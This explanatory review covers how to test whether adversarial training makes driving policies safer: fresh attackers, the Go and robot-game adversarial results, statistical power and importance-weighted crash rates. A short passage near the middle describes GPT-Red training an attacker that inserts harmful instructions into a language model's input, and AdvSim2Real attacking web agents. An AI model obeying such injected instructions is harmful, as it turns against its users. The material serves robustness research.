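A lower crash rate after training doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle drives more safely, whether it trained on attacks, ordinary traffic or a mixture. The vehicle may have learned how one particular attacker behaves, or it may have learned to stay still. The test may also have been easy from the start. Ruling out these explanations takes several tests.

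### Six tests in order

The developer freezes the retrained vehicle and then runs these tests:

| Test | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| The vehicle before retraining, in every test below | Retraining produced a score that the vehicle already had |
| The attacker used in training | The vehicle learned to handle the attacks, because training ran to the end |
| Attackers it never met in training | A memorised answer to one opponent is a general skill |
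| A fresh attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained vehicle | The weaknesses are gone, because existing attackers no longer find them |
| Ordinary traffic, counting crashes and route completion | A vehicle that hardly moves, or has forgotten normal driving, is safe |
| Real dangerous events kept out of training | Escaping from simulated attackers carries over to the dangers that people cause |

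The developer can also train a second copy of the original vehicle in ordinary traffic for the same extra time. Without this comparison, the developer can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of more practice.

Most driving studies run only some of these tests. Srinivasan and colleagues compared their vehicle before and after retraining, against the attackers it had trained with, which covers the first two rows. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests more widely, using recorded traffic and four attack generators. Cai and colleagues' VCAT study neither tests against a fresh attacker nor measures route completion. *LLM-attacker* (2025), which uses a language model to choose the attacking cars, measures both crashes and route completion in normal traffic, with one attacker and with two. Training against two attackers roughly halved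 collisions compared with log replay, in both normal and dangerous scenes.

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that tests a vehicle in the same place with and without an attack. The vehicle first drives through a recorded scene in which the other cars repeat their real movements. The platform then picks a dangerous path for one of those cars, based on how the vehicle just drove, and runs the scene again. The final score is the average driving quality multiplied by the share of the route completed. A vehicle that drives perfectly for half the route and then stops therefore scores 0.5, whereas it would get full marks if only crashes were counted.

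### Why the fresh attacker matters

The old attacker may fail against the retrained policy only because it was trained to beat the previous one.

Training a fresh attacker is a better test than training the old one a little longer. In the earlier example with three manoeuvres, an attacker that had settled on cut-ins needed more than 1,700 further updates before it used sudden braking half the time. A fresh attacker with the original starting probabilities needed only about a hundred.

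Gleave and colleagues ran this test on their simulated runner, which a blocker could defeat by lying contorted on the ground. Retraining the runner cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But new blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the old one had before. They exploited a different weakness by lying in the runner's way and tripping it, whereas the old blocker had made it fall without touching it.

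The same experiment shows why the test protocol should include ordinary opponents. A runner retrained only against the attacker forgot how to play against a normal blocker. A second runner, retrained against either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each episode, forgot less. The normal blocker beat this second runner in 57% of episodes and the original runner in 48%.

### Repeated rounds of retraining

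*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether many rounds of attack and retraining would eventually remove the weaknesses of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Earlier attackers had beaten KataGo by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, even though they were so weak in general that amateurs could defeat them.

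Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, the final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. They then trained a new attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. It beat the final defender in 81% of games after using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.

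That result was for a defender that searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions the new attacker won only 4% of games, so more search helped a lot. But the attacker from the last round still won 42% when the defender searched 65,536 positions. It also exploited a ring of stones, in a variation that a human player would handle as easily as the original. Nine rounds had taught the program to recognise only particular rings.

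Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing. Across their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. A low crash rate against known attackers is therefore relatively easy to achieve, and a developer who doesn't train a fresh attacker skips the step that takes far more computing.

Newer studies outside driving report mixed results. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut the known attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch found a different weakness. In the game StarCraft II, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an existing defence collapsed when the attackers were retrained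 and their density on the map changed.

The results for language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker to insert harmful instructions into a model's input, and trains a varied group of defending models alongside it. The defenders' resistance on held-out tests rose almost steadily during training, and rose faster and further than when the attackers did not learn.

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) gave software agents that carry out tasks on websites three rounds of adversarial training, then tested them against Kimi-K3, a large model that had played no part in the training. The original agent completed 74.89% of its tasks without attacks and 23.00% under Kimi-K3's attacks. The retrained agents completed 29.67%, 30.33% and 30.72% under Kimi-K3's attacks after successive rounds, so most of the improvement came from the first round. Kimi-K3 was an unseen attacker, but it was not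 a fresh one in the strict sense because nobody had trained it to beat the final agent.

### Evidence that robustness can spread

Bui and colleagues report broader protection in the same family of robot games that Gleave and colleagues used. They retrained victims against a mixture of the ordinary opponent and an attacker, using either their own attacker, which imitates the victim to forecast its moves, or an older one, such as Guo, Wu and colleagues' from 2021. The table gives the share of rounds the victim won, not counting draws.

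| Game | Ordinary opponent, original victim → retrained on imitation attacker | Imitation attacker, original victim | Imitation attacker, retrained on 2021 attacker | Imitation attacker, retrained on imitation attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker against goalkeeper | 71% → 87% | 10% | 52% | 91% |
| Runner against blocker | 62% → 72% | 33% | 58% | 88% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 93% → 95% | 14% | 46% | 41% |
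| Sumo, four-legged robots | 44% → 33% | 20% | 19% | 20% |

The fourth column is the best evidence because its victims were never trained against the imitation attacker. In three of the four games, they resisted it far better than the original victim. The gains against the ordinary opponent are less surprising, since the retraining included that opponent. The four-legged robots got worse against it.

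This is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' findings. All of the attackers in the table had learned to beat the original victim, so they may exploit some of the same weaknesses, and removing those weaknesses protects against several attackers at once. Gleave and colleagues found the new failures by training a fresh attacker against the retrained victim, which Bui and colleagues did not do.

### When a fresh attacker fails

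A newly trained attacker may fail because the vehicle is robust or because the attacker was trained badly. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied simulated robots under attackers that falsify the robots' observations. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one defended robot often produced ineffective attackers against another. Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per robot, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work.

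Few groups have the resources to train large numbers of attackers in a driving simulator. A developer could instead train new attackers against the retrained vehicle, using several settings and starting points, and report how the strongest one does. The developer should also run the same procedure on the original vehicle. If the new attackers can't beat the original either, their failure against the retrained vehicle is little evidence that retraining made it safer.

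In driving, the fresh attacker must also obey the same limits as the training attacker, such as a traffic prior, or it can ram the vehicle. Kuutti and colleagues came close to this test when they tried new attackers on their retrained vehicle, but that vehicle only had to follow another car.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose the original vehicle crashes in 2% of episodes and the retrained one in 1%. To detect a difference between two crash rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each vehicle needs roughly

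$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

episodes. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 2% and 1%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Safer vehicles need more test episodes to compare. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 episodes per vehicle, while distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500.

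Many published differences are too small to confirm with the tests that were run. Training on Mei and colleagues' solvable attacks lowered the crash rate in normal traffic from 15.95% to 14.79%. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 15,000 independent episodes per vehicle, but their test set had 98 scenes. Testing both vehicles on the same scenes reduces the number of episodes needed, because differences in scene difficulty then cancel out. Repeated runs of one scene are not a substitute for testing on many different scenes.

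A perfect score is also uncertain when it comes from few episodes. In 50 episodes without an attacker, Sharif and Marijan's cars never hit another car. If the true rate of such collisions were 5.8% per episode, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 independent episodes.

### Seeds and overlapping deviations

Testing one retrained vehicle over thousands of episodes measures its crash rate precisely but gives little evidence about the training method, because the outcome of training also depends on random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the scenes. A number called the seed fixes these choices. To compare two methods, a developer has to train several vehicles with each, using different seeds, and treat each vehicle's crash rate as one measurement.

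Papers usually report the average over seeds with a standard deviation, such as 14 ± 2% and 12 ± 2%. These ranges overlap, but that alone doesn't settle whether the methods differ. The standard deviation describes how much single vehicles vary. The uncertainty of an average is smaller and shrinks as the number of vehicles grows. For the difference between two averages, each from $m$ vehicles with standard deviation $s$, it is

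$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{s^2}{m}}$$

With five vehicles per method, this standard error is 1.26 points. The difference of 2 points is 1.6 times as large, less than the 2.3 times that the usual 5% threshold requires for so few vehicles. With 20 vehicles per method, the standard error is 0.63 points and the difference is 3.2 times as large, which is clear evidence, even though the ranges overlap exactly as before.

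### From a crash rate under attack to a crash rate on the road

Even a precise crash rate under attack says nothing directly about how often the vehicle would crash on the road, because the attacker makes dangerous events far more common than they are. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an episode $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as

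$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

and the estimated natural crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of test episodes.

Suppose a cut-in occurs in 50% of test episodes but in 0.1% of real ones. Each crash after a cut-in is then weighted by $0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002$. If 1,000 test episodes contain 500 cut-ins, 50 of which end in a crash, the raw crash rate is 5% and the weighted rate is $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.01\%$. A direct calculation gives the same rate, since 0.1% of real episodes contain a cut-in and 10% of those end in a crash.

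If one more crash happens in an episode without a cut-in, its weight is $0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998$, so it adds 0.2% to the estimate, 20 times as much as the other 50 together. A developer who looked only at the raw count would spend all the effort on cut-ins. The estimate can also be unstable when a few crashes account for most of the total weight.

The method works only if every event that could lead to a crash in natural traffic has some chance of occurring in the test. If an attacker always cuts in, the test contains no crashes from sudden braking, and reweighting can't account for them. The developer also needs to know how probable each event is in the test and in natural traffic. Many attackers come without a model of natural traffic, so their crash rates can't be converted into natural ones.

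### A test environment built for weighting

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all of its many steps. If the attacker's choice at each of six steps is ten times as likely as it would be in natural traffic, the weight is already one in a million. Andam and colleagues, who use the same kind of weights to train robots, warn that the weights can shrink to zero or grow enormously.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by interfering rarely. In their 2023 test environment, the surrounding cars behave like the drivers in large recordings of real traffic. A neural network intervenes only at critical moments, when it sets the probability $\varepsilon$ that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. That car's other options share the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ in their natural proportions. At all other steps the ratio is 1, so the weight doesn't change.

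The network's reward isn't for causing as many crashes as possible. It is 0 without a crash, and with one it is

$$r(x) = -W_\pi(x)\, W_b(x)$$

where $W_\pi$ is the crash's weight under the network's current policy and $W_b$ its weight under the policy that collects the training data. A crash that is common in nature but rare in the test has a large weight and brings a large penalty, so the network learns to make such crashes more frequent. This keeps the final estimate from depending on a few heavily weighted crashes.

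The network's training data come from a fixed policy that attacks with 1% probability at critical moments. When Feng and colleagues instead trained the network on data it had collected itself, the environment underestimated the crash rate. The network could avoid penalties by no longer producing the crashes that were hardest to evaluate.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed about 20,000 times as often in this environment as in natural traffic (0.321% of episodes versus 0.0000158%). After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed, both overall and for each type of crash. It took about 91,000 episodes to reach a 30% margin of error, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The same environment also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, about a thousand times faster than natural traffic, which suggests that it could be used to compare a vehicle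 before and after retraining.

The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each.

These results are strong evidence that weighted tests can replace a vast amount of simulated driving, but their estimates are only as realistic as the traffic model. The tests varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or roadworks. For the track tests, Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model, and the car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so its cameras did not have to detect them. With a margin of 30%, the tests would also miss small improvements. They would show that retraining had halved the crash rate, but not that retraining had lowered it by a tenth.

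### Driving in unseen situations

Weighting can't help with events that the test never contains, and most learned attackers only move other cars. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on other kinds of events, such as animals on the road, unfamiliar obstacles and completely blocked streets. The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one thing about it while keeping the place, traffic and destination the same. A drop in performance from the first route to the second therefore comes from that change.

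The table gives success rates averaged over three test runs. The last column is the difference divided by the success rate on the familiar routes, as *BLUE* (2026) describes.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
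| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

All seven learned models got worse on the changed routes, by 22.8% on average. PlanT 2.0 did best on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones, so someone testing only on familiar routes would have chosen the wrong model. The expert's results show that nearly all the changed routes are solvable, at least for a driver with access to the simulator's exact information.

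PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, so poor perception doesn't explain its failures. Its score at a construction site fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around whatever blocks the lane. TransFuser++ failed similarly when the sign was missing. When a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. The models handled harmless distractions well, though PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly.

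The three runs retest the same trained models, so they don't show how much results would vary if each model were trained again. CARLA is only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to real roads. They omit route completion because the routes average only 219 metres and a vehicle can nearly always finish them. A developer would therefore still need longer drives to detect over-caution. They also did not compare any model before and after training against a learned attacker. Testing a model on the 100 pairs before and after such training would show whether practice with reckless cars also helps a vehicle stop for a blocked road.
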